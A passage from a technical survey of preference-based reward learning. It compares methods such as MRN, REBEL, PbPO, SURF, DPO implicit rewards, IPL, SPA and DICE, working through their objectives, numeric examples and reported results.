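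The size of MRN's lead depends on how well the competing methods performed. In this comparison, SURF did about as well as PEBBLE on the walking robots, whereas Hu and colleagues found SURF well ahead on the Walker with the same 100 labels. MRN also has an extra setting, the interval between outer updates, which Liu and colleagues chose separately for different tasks. It was 1,000 steps for the Walker, 3,000 for the four-legged robot, and 5,000 or 10,000 for the others. This tuning may account for some of MRN's lead.

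On the Walker and door tasks, they also varied the budget from 100 to 2,000 labels. As in the earlier tests of SURF, the methods' results became more similar as the number of labels grew.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to a more accurate Q-function, which they compared with the true Q-values on ten trajectories. On the Walker, the mean squared error was 0.12 for PEBBLE, 0.10 for MRN and 0.07 for the learner with the true reward. On the door task it was 0.52, 0.48 and 0.45. The explanation is plausible, but these figures support it only weakly. MRN's lead on each task is about one and a half standard errors over ten runs, and the comparison depends on giving learned and true values the same zero and scale, which the labels don't determine.

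The MRN paper also proves that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the gradient of the outer loss shrinks towards zero as training goes on. This shows that training settles down, but not that it finds the right reward. The paper lists two other limits: MRN depends on label quality, and it can't separate good from bad actions within one trajectory.

### Adding the policy's own value

A simpler option is to put the policy's expected return straight into the loss. Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, point out that the policy decides which behaviour the learner collects next, yet the reward model's training ignores the policy. They add a term that they call the agent preference. In one version of their paper, the reward model maximises

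$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_{\hat r}(y_n)+\lambda V_\pi(\hat r),\qquad V_\pi(\hat r)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h \gamma^h\,\hat r(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

where $P_{\hat r}(y_n)$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the $n$-th label and $\lambda>0$ sets the weight of the new term. The derivative of $V_\pi$ with respect to the reward of one state and action is the discounted number of times that the policy visits it. The term therefore raises the reward of whatever the policy currently does, in proportion to how often it does it. This makes the reward model optimistic about the current policy.

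In another version of the paper, the value term has a minus sign. This version starts from the two-level problem, in which the policy must be optimal for the learned reward, and maximises a lower bound on the objective. One way to get such a bound is to subtract a penalty for any shortfall from the optimal value, $\lambda[V^*(\hat r)-V_\pi(\hat r)]$. If no reward is negative, $V_\pi(\hat r)$ can't be negative either, so dropping it gives a lower bound equal to the log-likelihood minus $\lambda V^*(\hat r)$. Training on this bound makes the reward model pessimistic, because it lowers the reward for what the best available policy does.

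The same version still describes its term as raising the current policy's return, which is what the plus sign would do. Its summary formula also minimises the log-likelihood of the labels, which can't be intended. Anyone reproducing REBEL would have to determine the sign from the code, and the two signs lead to opposite behaviour.

### A constant can swamp the value term

A raw value term is flawed whether it is added to the loss or subtracted from it, because shifting every reward by a constant changes the term but not the preference loss. Suppose the reward model gives segment A 0.06 per step and segment B 0.04. Adding 0.9 to the reward of every step doesn't change the preference loss, which depends only on the difference between the segments' total rewards. But it raises the discounted value of a policy that keeps behaving as in A from 6 to 96, since with $\gamma=0.99$ the discounted sum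 of a constant reward is about 100 times the reward per step.

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step changes REBEL's objective by about $100\lambda c$, but doesn't change the fit to the labels as long as the two segments in each comparison have the same length. If the reward is unbounded, the learner can therefore improve the objective without limit by raising every reward when the $\lambda$ term has a plus sign, or lowering every reward when it has a minus sign.

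Limiting each step's reward to between −1 and 1 with a hyperbolic tangent stops the runaway growth, but the value term still pushes the reward towards the limit, where the function is nearly flat. After the shift in this example, a new label would change the network only about a tenth as much as before, so the learner would correct its errors more slowly.

REBEL's second version assumes "without loss of generality" that rewards are never negative. Adding a large enough constant makes any bounded reward positive without changing the preference loss, but it changes the value term. The assumption does keep the rewards in the pessimistic version from decreasing without limit.

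In tasks where an episode can end early, adding a constant to the reward also changes which policy is best. A positive constant rewards the robot for every extra step it survives, and a negative one rewards it for finishing quickly.

MRN largely avoids the problem because it uses only the difference between two Q-values. Once the Q-function has adjusted to the new rewards, adding a constant $c$ to the reward raises both Q-values by $100c$, which cancels in the difference. The cancellation is only approximate after MRN's single training step, which may raise one Q-value more than the other. A value term can avoid the problem in the same way if we subtract a baseline, such as the value of some other policy under the same reward.

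### When the term rewards existing habits

A baseline removes the effect of the constant, but an optimistic term still favours the current policy over others. Suppose the Walker shuffles and people prefer walking. A fraction $f$ of the labels compare the two, always in favour of walking. Keep the 50-step total for walking, $R_W$, fixed for simplicity. The value of shuffling is about twice its 50-step total, $R_S$, because a steady reward counts 100 times in the value and 50 times in the segment. The part of the objective that depends on $R_S$ is then

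$$f\log P(W\succ S)+2\lambda R_S,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$1-P(W\succ S)=\frac{2\lambda}{f}.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, the model predicts that people prefer walking to shuffling with a probability of 0.98 if every label compares the two, but only 0.60 if 5% of labels do. In the 5% case, the model no longer favors walking at $\lambda=0.0125$, and at higher values it scores shuffling above walking, even though everyone who compared them chose walking. The ordinary preference loss would have pushed the probability towards 1 in each case. The added term therefore entrenches a habit when few labels address it, which is also when the learner most needs help.

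The pessimistic minus sign causes the same error later in training. While the Walker shuffles, the minus sign lowers the reward for shuffling and encourages the robot to try something else. Once the Walker walks, it lowers the reward for walking, and the calculation again gives $2\lambda/f$ as the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer. The minus sign is therefore most harmful once the policy is good, whereas the plus sign is most harmful while the policy is poor. Reducing $\lambda$ during training, as RUNE does with its exploration bonus, would limit the harm from the minus sign.

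Chakraborty and colleagues defend the plus sign by arguing that a high return for the current policy keeps the new reward close to the previous one, on which that policy trained. They compare this to the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original version during preference training, and note that robots have no such stable starting model. But a high return doesn't guarantee that the two rewards are close, as the shift from 6 to 96 shows. REBEL's term also ties the reward to whatever the robot happens to do, rather than to a model that has already learned a lot from human writing, as the language model penalty does.

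They also argue that if no early trajectory gets near a distant goal, people can't rank the trajectories meaningfully, and that a goal placed halfway would be easier to learn. This is a sensible argument for intermediate goals, but the value term raises the reward of places the robot already visits, which may not be on the way to the goal.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that REBEL improves sample efficiency by up to 70% over PEBBLE and SURF on DeepMind Control Suite and robot-arm tasks. They measured efficiency by return per episode, so this doesn't mean 70% fewer labels. REBEL outperformed both methods in the learning curves for Walker and Cheetah, which average three runs with scripted teachers that sometimes make mistakes and come without a stated label budget. Because the signs conflict, it is hard to credit the result to either optimism or pessimism.

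### Setting the reward model against the policy

PbPO (preference-based policy optimisation) combines pessimism with a baseline. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, trains language models in episodes. In each episode the method collects labels, forms the set $\mathcal R$ of all reward functions that explain the labels almost as well as the best one, and chooses the new policy by

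$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},r)\big].$$

Here $J(\pi,r)$ is the average reward of the policy's responses and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy from the previous episode. A reward function belongs to $\mathcal R$ if it gives the labels a log-likelihood within a chosen margin of the maximum.

For example, suppose the margin is 2 and there are three candidate reward functions and two candidate policies, C and D.

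| Reward function | Log-likelihood of the labels | Gain of C over the previous policy | Gain of D over the previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −21 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −30 | 2.0 | −4.0 |

PbPO excludes the third function because it fits the labels too poorly. An ordinary learner would use the first function, which fits best, and choose C. PbPO compares the worst cases for C and D under the remaining functions, −1.0 and 0.5, and chooses D.

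This rule guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the previous one if the true reward is in $\mathcal R$. Keeping the previous policy gives a gain of zero under every reward function, so the best worst-case gain can't be negative. The guarantee requires an exact solution, which nobody can compute for a neural network.

The practical version therefore trains the reward model by gradient descent on

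$$J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},r)-\beta\sum_{n}\log P_r(y_n),$$

and alternates this with policy updates. The policy's value has a plus sign in a loss that the reward model minimises, so the model is pessimistic about the current policy relative to the previous one. It lowers the score of responses that the policy has started to give more often, unless the labels support them.

If every response gets one score, adding a constant to all scores raises both policies' values equally, so the constant cancels. Jia also tests a reward model that scores each token (a word or part of a word) and adds up the scores. A constant added to each token's score doesn't cancel if the new policy writes longer responses than the old one. But the labels limit this constant, because it changes the predicted preference between a long response and a short one.

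PbPO can't entrench a new habit the way an optimistic term can, but it also marks down real improvements until labels confirm them. This effect fades as labels accumulate, because the loss adds up the log-likelihoods instead of averaging them. With $\beta=0.04$ and 32 labels per episode, the average log-likelihood has a weight of about 1.3 after the first episode and 384 after 300. With $\beta=0$ the labels drop out of the loss, and in Jia's experiments the reward model failed to learn effectively. Setting $\beta$ to 0.04 or 0.1 gave similar results, both better than with smaller values.

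Pessimism alone would do little to make the learner try unfamiliar responses. PbPO explores with a separate policy, which Jia calls the enhancer. It trains the enhancer to write responses that differ from the previous policy's in ways that earlier labels hardly cover. Each query compares a response from the enhancer with one from the previous policy.

Jia tested PbPO on LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B, two open language models with about 7 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied 9,600 labels over 300 episodes, in place of human labellers. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over three runs on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. The PbPO rows use the token-level reward model. Online PPO trains a reward model in the ordinary way on new labels from each episode.

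| Method | Episodes | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| Online direct preference optimisation | 300 | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| Online PPO | 300 | 49.9 | 67.6 |
| PbPO | 100 | 52.7 | 69.2 |
| PbPO | 300 | 57.6 | 72.4 |

After a third of the episodes, PbPO was already ahead of both competitors. Jia removed its parts one at a time on LLaMA2-7B to find out which mattered. Training the reward model on the labels alone, without the policy's value, made the results significantly worse. Removing the enhancer also lowered final performance, but by less. The drop without the policy's value is the most direct evidence from any of the three methods that a policy term in the loss helps.

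The result is still evidence about GPT-4's judgement rather than people's. GPT-4 was much stronger than the two models trained on its choices between answers, so those choices could have passed on knowledge as well as preferences. Accuracy on exam questions is also an indirect measure of whether a reward model has captured what people want.

Jia's theory covers a simpler case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The number of labels needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy grows as $\kappa^2d^2/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. Jia calls the underlying bound nearly optimal, which is true apart from $\kappa$. This factor grows with the largest possible difference between two rewards, from about 150 for a difference of 5 to about 22,000 for a difference of 10. It grows because answers to very one-sided comparisons reveal little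 about the exact size of the difference.

### When the reward changes its own test data

MRN tests the Q-function on a fixed set of labels. In a real training loop, a change to the reward also changes the policy, and with it the behaviour that people will compare next. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* includes this effect in the objective:

$$\min_\psi\;\mathbb{E}_{A,B\sim\pi_\psi}\big[\ell(A,B;\psi)\big],$$

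where $\pi_\psi$ is the best policy for the reward with parameters $\psi$, and $\ell$ is the ordinary preference loss on a pair of its trajectories. The full derivative, called the hypergradient, has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\psi\ell\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\sum_{(s,a)\in A,B}\nabla_\psi\log\pi_\psi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

The first part improves the fit to the current pairs, as ordinary training does. The second changes the reward so that the policy produces fewer pairs with a high loss.

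That second part can favor a worse policy. Suppose people always prefer walking to falling but find any two walks equally good, so they choose between walks at random. If a robot always walks, every comparison is a coin toss, and the loss is 0.69 per pair. If it falls half the time, half its pairs have a clear winner, and the average loss is only about 0.35. The objective therefore favors the robot that falls. The inner problem limits this effect, because a reward that puts walking far above falling normally leads to a policy that walks. But the limit is weaker if the policy keeps a lot of randomness.

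To compute the second part, the learner has to know how the best policy responds to the reward. An earlier method obtained this from the matrix of second derivatives of the policy's objective. For a network with 2.6 million parameters, that matrix has about 7 trillion entries. The 2026 paper avoids it by using a known property of the entropy-regularised objective, under which the best policy has the form

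$$\pi_\psi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\tau},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_\psi\log\pi_\psi(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{\tau}\big(\nabla_\psi Q(s,a)-\nabla_\psi V(s)\big).$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how random the policy is. A change to the reward makes an action more likely if it raises that action's future reward by more than the average for that state. The gradient of $Q$ is a discounted sum of future reward gradients, so the learner can estimate it like an ordinary Q-function, with $\nabla_\psi\hat r$ in place of the reward. The formula is exact only if the policy network can represent the best policy, and the paper bounds the error when it can't. Adding a constant to every reward shifts $Q$ and $V$ equally and leaves the policy unchanged, so this formulation has no constant-shift problem. The theory still assumes bounded rewards to keep the returns finite.

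The resulting algorithm, AHO, achieved higher returns than an earlier two-level method on the Walker and Cheetah tasks, in five runs with a scripted teacher. The experiment included no other baseline, so it doesn't show whether the two-level approach beats PEBBLE, MRN or QPA.

The experiment also departs from the theory in ways that make the gain hard to interpret. It set the temperature $\tau$ to 100, which multiplies the second part of the hypergradient by 0.01. If the robot's policy used the same temperature, an action with a Q-value 10 points higher would be only about 1.1 times as likely, so the policy would be too random for good control. The policy therefore probably used a lower temperature than the gradient formula.

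The theory also assumes new labelled pairs from the current policy at every reward update. In practice, the learner must have reused old pairs many times, because it had only 500 labels over 500,000 steps and trained on batches of 128 pairs. The improved sample complexity in the paper's title refers to simulated experience, not labels. To reach a target error of $\epsilon$, the proof requires a number of reward updates proportional to $1/\epsilon$, each with a number of new labelled pairs proportional to $1/\epsilon$, so reducing the error tenfold would take about a hundred times as many labels.

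## Can the learner label its own behaviour?

The learner can predict labels itself. Unlike an extra loss term, these pseudo-labels increase the number of labels, and they take no human time, but they can repeat the learner's mistakes. They can come from the reward model, as in SURF, or from the policy.

### Labels from the reward model

In SURF, the policy supplies the behaviour and the reward model supplies the label. Each training batch combines human-labelled pairs with four times as many unlabelled pairs from the replay buffer. An unlabelled pair counts only if the predicted probability $P$ of its likelier winner exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

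$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{human}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[P>\tau]\,L_{\text{pseudo}}.$$

Park and colleagues set $\lambda=1$ and $\tau$ to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task.

Suppose the model gives segment A a 99% chance of winning. A pseudo-label in favour of A then raises A's total with a gradient of size only 0.01. If a person would also choose A, the label is right but changes almost nothing. If a person would choose B, the pseudo-label still raises A's total slightly, whereas a human label would lower it with a gradient of size 0.99.

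One human answer could therefore outweigh 99 of these wrong pseudo-labels, but the learner has to query a person to get it. SURF chooses queries on which its reward models disagree, so it tends to miss mistakes they all share. If all the models overrate hopping, the policy hops more, the buffer fills with hopping, and the learner generates more pseudo-labels that favour it. Random queries about recent behaviour, like QPA's, would be more likely to show a person the hop.

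The training signal also weakens as the model becomes more confident. If each training step moves the gap $d$ between the two totals by a small amount proportional to $1/(1+e^d)$, then $e^d+d$ grows at a constant rate. Doubling the gap from its value at 99% confidence takes about 95 times as long as reaching 99% from 50%. Training on confident pseudo-labels therefore rarely causes sudden harm, but it never corrects the initial error.

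Pseudo-labels with so little force can still help because SURF predicts the winner from the full segments, then trains on shorter copies cropped from them. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between the segments' total predicted rewards. If the gap is only 2 in a cropped copy, the model gives A an 88% chance there, and the pseudo-label has a force of 0.12. Training thus teaches the model to match its full-segment predictions on the cropped copies.

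On the Walker with 100 human labels, Park and colleagues found that thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 worked about equally well, while 0.95 did worse. Performance also dropped slightly with seven unlabelled pairs per labelled pair, probably because the reward model overfitted to its own labels.

### Retraining a reward model on the policy's outputs

Reinforcement learning changes a language model's responses, for example by making them much longer, so a reward model trained on earlier responses becomes less reliable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) retrain the reward model on the trained policy's outputs without collecting new human labels. They then use the retrained reward model to train a new policy, starting again from the model trained only on example answers. Their method, RLP, has two variants.

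To create synthetic preferences, the learner samples ten responses to each instruction and groups those with the same meaning, using a separate language model to check whether two responses imply each other. If the largest group contains at least half the responses, the learner takes its highest-scoring member as the winner and a random response from outside the group as the loser. For example, if seven answers give Canberra as Australia's capital and three give Sydney, the learner creates a preference for Canberra. If the counts are reversed, it creates an incorrect preference for Sydney with equal confidence.

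This rule mostly selects questions on which the policy's answers agree. A request for synonyms of "tenacious" had a confidence of 0.7, so RLP used it. A question about which fruit would go well in a fruit salad had a confidence of 0.2, so RLP rejected it. The synthetic labels therefore reflect correctness more than taste, although taste is often the reason for collecting human labels.

**Multi-view learning.** This variant creates no preferences. It treats two responses to the same instruction as two views of one thing and turns each into a probability distribution over an internal representation, $z_1$ or $z_2$. It then adds

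$$L_M=-I(z_1;z_2)+D(z_1,z_2)$$

to the preference loss with a weight of 0.5. The mutual information $I$ rewards the model for keeping what the two responses share, and the divergence $D$ penalises differences between their representations. This should remove superficial differences in wording. But the two responses may also differ in quality, which is exactly what a reward model has to detect, so the method relies on the human labels to keep that information.

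Lang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models and measured how often a judge preferred the models' responses to those of an older OpenAI model. On the 805 instructions of AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that uses language models to imitate human raters, ordinary reinforcement learning won 46.8% of comparisons, multi-view learning 49.1% and synthetic preferences 50.2%. With human labels and human judges, the figures were 55.1%, 56.5% and 57.4%, in the same order. Each figure has a sampling error of almost two percentage points, so these gains are modest evidence. RLP also did better on two other benchmarks, but they had only 100 and 80 instructions.

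Lang and colleagues compared several ways of labelling the policy's outputs to see where the gain came from. They checked the labels against AlpacaFarm's simulated raters.

| Source of the new labels | Correct labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary reinforcement learning) | – | 46.8% |
| Policy, prompted to judge a pair | 52% | 46.0% |
| Original reward model, ranking a pair | 56% | 48.9% |
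| Largest group, for every instruction | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group, when confident | 59% | 50.2% |

Even the best labels were wrong 41% of the time. If the errors were random, each label would carry about 0.02 bits, so it would take roughly 40 to match one reliable label. The reward model's own rankings produced more than half of RLP's gain, although they contained no new information about preferences. Some of the benefit may therefore come from adapting the reward model to the policy's current outputs, as *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* also suggests.

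Length may also explain some of it. The synthetic winners averaged 510 characters and the losers 449, so retraining could have taught the reward model to prefer longer answers.

### Reading a reward from a policy

RLP's majority rule uses only the policy's responses. A policy trained on preferences also contains a reward function, which the learner can compute from its probabilities. To derive it, start from the usual training objective for language models,

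$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before preference training, and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it. The scale $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

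where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The implicit reward of a response is thus the scaled log-ratio of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the learner compares two responses to the same prompt. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are their log-ratios, the Bradley-Terry model gives

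$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell_A-\ell_B)}}.$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this probability into the cross-entropy loss and trains the policy on the labels. It needs no separate reward model, and the trained policy can act as one.

For example, if $\beta=0.1$ and the log-ratio difference is 5, training has multiplied the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 150, but the predicted preference for A is only $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.62. Reaching SURF's threshold of 0.99 would take a difference of about 46.

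Log-ratios also add up over the tokens in a response, which can favour longer responses. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02. A 100-token response then has a log-ratio of 2 and a 400-token response has a log-ratio of 8, so the longer one is preferred with a probability of 0.65 even though no part of it is better.

### Reading a reward from a Q-function

In control, an action affects later states, so the policy's log-ratio alone doesn't give the reward for a single step. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, recover that reward from the Q-function. They subtract the discounted value of the next state:

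$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

If a step of the Walker has a Q-value of 80 and the next state's value is also 80, then with $\gamma=0.99$ the implied reward is 0.8. This is a small difference between large numbers. An error of 1% in the Q-value alone would double the implied reward or reduce it to zero.

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) adds up these implied rewards over each segment, puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the Q-function on the human labels. Unlike Meta-Reward-Net, IPL scores a segment only on its own steps. It alternates this training with updates to the value function, so that the Q-function moves towards the Q-function of the best policy for the implied reward. With only one step and no next state, IPL reduces to DPO.

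The labels don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so the Q-values could grow without limit. To prevent this, Hejna and Sadigh penalise the square of the implied reward. Without this penalty, the score fell from 74 to 10 on one task with a simulated hopping robot and from 60 to 5 on a walking task.

The IPL paper compares IPL with an ordinary reward model on five robot-arm tasks, using fixed recordings and scripted preferences. The table averages the paper's success rates over the five tasks.

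| Labels | Separate reward model | IPL |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 49% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 55% |
| 4,000 | 60% | 63% |

IPL and the ordinary reward model perform similarly, except at 2,000 labels, where the ordinary reward model did unusually badly on one task. IPL's main advantage is removing a network and its settings. It shows no sign of needing fewer labels when labels are scarcest. With real human preferences, IPL matched or beat the ordinary reward model on six of eight datasets, and its results across the eight varied less between runs. However, its implied reward keeps changing as the policy improves, which sometimes made training unstable.

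Hejna and Sadigh use the implied reward to fit human labels and do not use it to create new ones.

### Self-labelling with few labels

Several groups have used language models' implicit rewards to label data. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of the UltraFeedback dataset. Their method, SPA, has two stages.

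1. The learner trains the initial model on the 2,000 labelled pairs with DPO.

2. It takes a new set of prompts, samples two responses to each from the current policy, and labels the one with the higher implicit reward as the winner. It then trains the policy on these labels with DPO and repeats the process with more prompts. The three rounds used 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts.

Kim and colleagues measured the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is also the judge. The model won 7.7% of comparisons after DPO on the 2,000 pairs and 21.1% after SPA. With a correction for response length, the rise was smaller, from 9.0% to 15.4%. A similar model trained on all of UltraFeedback scored 10.0%, or 11.8% with the length correction, but it had learned from a fixed set of responses, whereas SPA kept training on new ones from its own policy.

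In a fairer comparison, Kim and colleagues kept the repeated training and changed the labeller. The length-corrected win rate was 11.9% with labels from PairRM, a separate reward model trained on a large set of preferences, and 9.3% when they prompted the policy to judge its own responses in words. They suggest that PairRM became less accurate as the policy's responses changed, while the implicit reward changed along with the policy.

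They also varied the number of initial labels. The table gives length-corrected win rates after two rounds.

| Share of UltraFeedback's labels | Approximate number | DPO | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 500 | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| 1.7% | 1,000 | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 3.3% | 2,000 | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| 10% | 6,000 | 11.4% | 18.5% |

By this measure, SPA with 1,000 labels slightly outperformed DPO with 6,000. SPA's gain grew from 2.5 percentage points with 500 labels to about 7 with 2,000 or more, whereas SURF's gain was largest with the fewest labels. One plausible reason is that 500 labels barely changed the initial model, which scored 7.6%, so its log-ratios contained little information about preferences for SPA to use.

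However, the savings are in GPT-4 labels rather than human labels. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists UltraFeedback among the datasets whose preferences come from language models. These results therefore show that SPA can spread GPT-4's preferences efficiently, but human preferences may be less consistent. The gain was also smaller on models that had already been trained more. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SPA raised the raw win rate from 25.4% to 34.8%, but the length-corrected rate only from 24.2% to 25.0%.

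Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, report that their method with 1% of UltraFeedback's labels consistently outperformed strong competitors with 10%. The method labels single responses instead of pairs. The learner scores each response by its average log-probability per token, finds the threshold that best separates winners from losers in the labelled data, and labels any unlabelled response above that threshold as good. Training relies on the labelled pairs at first and gradually gives these pseudo-labels more weight.

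A single threshold works only if scores are comparable across prompts, and preferences between responses to the same prompt don't ensure that. A list of the days of the week is much more predictable than a good poem, so it could pass the threshold even as a poor answer to its prompt. The paper proves that, with high probability, some threshold separates winners from losers, but only if their scores are very different. With 600 labelled pairs and a 5% chance of failure, the average scores would have to be about nine standard deviations apart. A typical reward model separates them far less clearly, so the result depends more on the experiments than on the theorem.

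### Does self-labelling do more than train harder?

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested self-labelling on models that had already trained on all of UltraFeedback. They measured how much more the learner can get from labels it has used before. Their method, DICE, samples 16 responses to each prompt and pairs the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting models scored 12.7% (Zephyr) and 18.2% (Llama 3).

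| Labels used for further training | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels again | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Policy, prompted as a judge | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| DICE | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

Training longer on the original labels helped little and made Zephyr much worse in the second round, so extra training steps alone don't explain the gain. Chen and colleagues think much of the gain comes from training on the policy's own recent responses.

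Let $\ell$ be a response's log-ratio between the current policy and the initial model. Suppose, as an ideal case, that a self-labelling learner keeps its predicted preferences as probabilities instead of rounding them to 0 or 1, fits them exactly, and uses the current policy as the new reference model. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the new policy's log-ratio to the current one is then also $\ell$, so its log-ratio to the initial model is $2\ell$.

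This is the policy that the original implicit reward would have produced with half the penalty $\beta$. If training had made A's probability rise 150 times as much as B's, the next round would raise this factor to about 22,000. In this ideal case, self-labelling only optimises the same reward more strongly, so it would magnify the reward's errors as much as its successes. Real training can do better by generalising from the responses it samples. It can also do worse, because SPA and DICE round each label, which pushes the policy further than the unrounded probabilities would.

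Wrong labels also have a much larger effect here than in SURF. At the start of each round, the policy equals its reference model, so the predicted preference for every pair is 0.5. Every self-label, right or wrong, then has a weight of 0.5 in the update, and a wrong self-label can cancel a correct human label on the same pair. SPA softens the lowest-confidence 10% of labels, which raised its length-corrected win rate by one percentage point.

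The length bias shows how quickly errors can build up. Before any correction, the responses DICE labelled as winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. One round of training on these uncorrected labels raised Zephyr's length-corrected win rate only from 12.7% to 13.3%. When Chen and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward, tuned so that winners and losers had about the same length, one round raised it to 18.9%. Most of the first round's measured gain therefore depended on a correction that the implicit reward couldn't supply.

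DICE also mixes the original labels into the training data in equal proportion, which gave the best results over two rounds. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds, and they warn that a poorly trained implicit reward can make the process collapse.

On 500 pairs of the policy's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 70% of the time, compared with 62% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. This result seems to conflict with *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which finds that implicit reward models tend to generalise worse than ordinary ones, especially to unfamiliar data, because they depend more on superficial features of individual tokens.

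Both results can be true, because Chen and colleagues tested the implicit reward on responses from the policy that defines it. They accept that ordinary reward models do better on a wider range of tasks when given plenty of data. An implicit reward may label the policy's current outputs well and still be a poor choice for training or auditing a different policy.

### Using human labels to correct self-labels

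Mixing in human labels dilutes the errors in self-labels without measuring them. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, estimate the errors and subtract them. Their method trains image generators, and its labels can come from the policy's implicit reward or from a separate vision-language model. Let $N$ be the number of pairs, $n$ the number with human labels, $g$ the labeller's prediction and $z$ the human label. With $L(g)$ and $L(z)$ for the loss under each label, the total is

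$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}}L(g)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}\big[L(z)-L(g)\big].$$

The second sum measures how much the loss changes when people's answers replace the self-labels. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, this corrects the average error on all pairs. The combined loss trains each human-labelled pair towards the target $g+\frac{N}{n}(z-g)$, and every other pair towards $g$.

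Suppose people have labelled 100 of 1,000 pairs, and for one of them the labeller gives A a 90% chance but the person chose B. The target for A becomes $0.9-10\times0.9=-8.1$. If the model also predicts 0.9, this pushes A's score down with a force of 9, ten times that of an ordinary human label. The force is larger because the pair also represents nine others on which the labeller may have made the same mistake. A careless human answer gets ten times the usual force too, so the correction reduces bias but adds noise.

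The correction needs human labels that the labeller hasn't trained on. If a policy has fitted its 100 human labels perfectly, $g=z$ for each one and the correction is zero, however wrong the policy is about the other 900 pairs. Choosing queries by disagreement would also bias the estimate, because the labeller's error rate on uncertain pairs differs from its rate on the rest. Pham and colleagues report that their method matched, and occasionally exceeded, training on fully human-labelled data.

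### Why pre-training matters

A language model already represents many differences between good and bad writing before it sees any preference labels. It may need only a few thousand labels to learn which of these differences matter, and it can then apply what it learned to new prompts. A robot's reward network usually starts from random weights, so it has to use the same 100 labels to learn both how to recognise a stumble and that people dislike stumbling.

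Kim and colleagues tested whether a language model could label its own responses without any preference data. They used the log-ratio of the probabilities that two models gave each response: a Mistral model trained to follow instructions and the original model, which had trained only on general text. SPA raised the length-corrected win rate from 10.1% to 11.6%. This suggests that the model learns some usable information about preferences in earlier training, although the gain is far smaller than with 2,000 labels. They also tried labelling by the policy's probability alone. After one more round, the win rate reached 12.8% with this method, compared with 15.1% with the log-ratio. A response's raw probability partly reflects how common its wording is, whereas the log-ratio isolates what later training changed.

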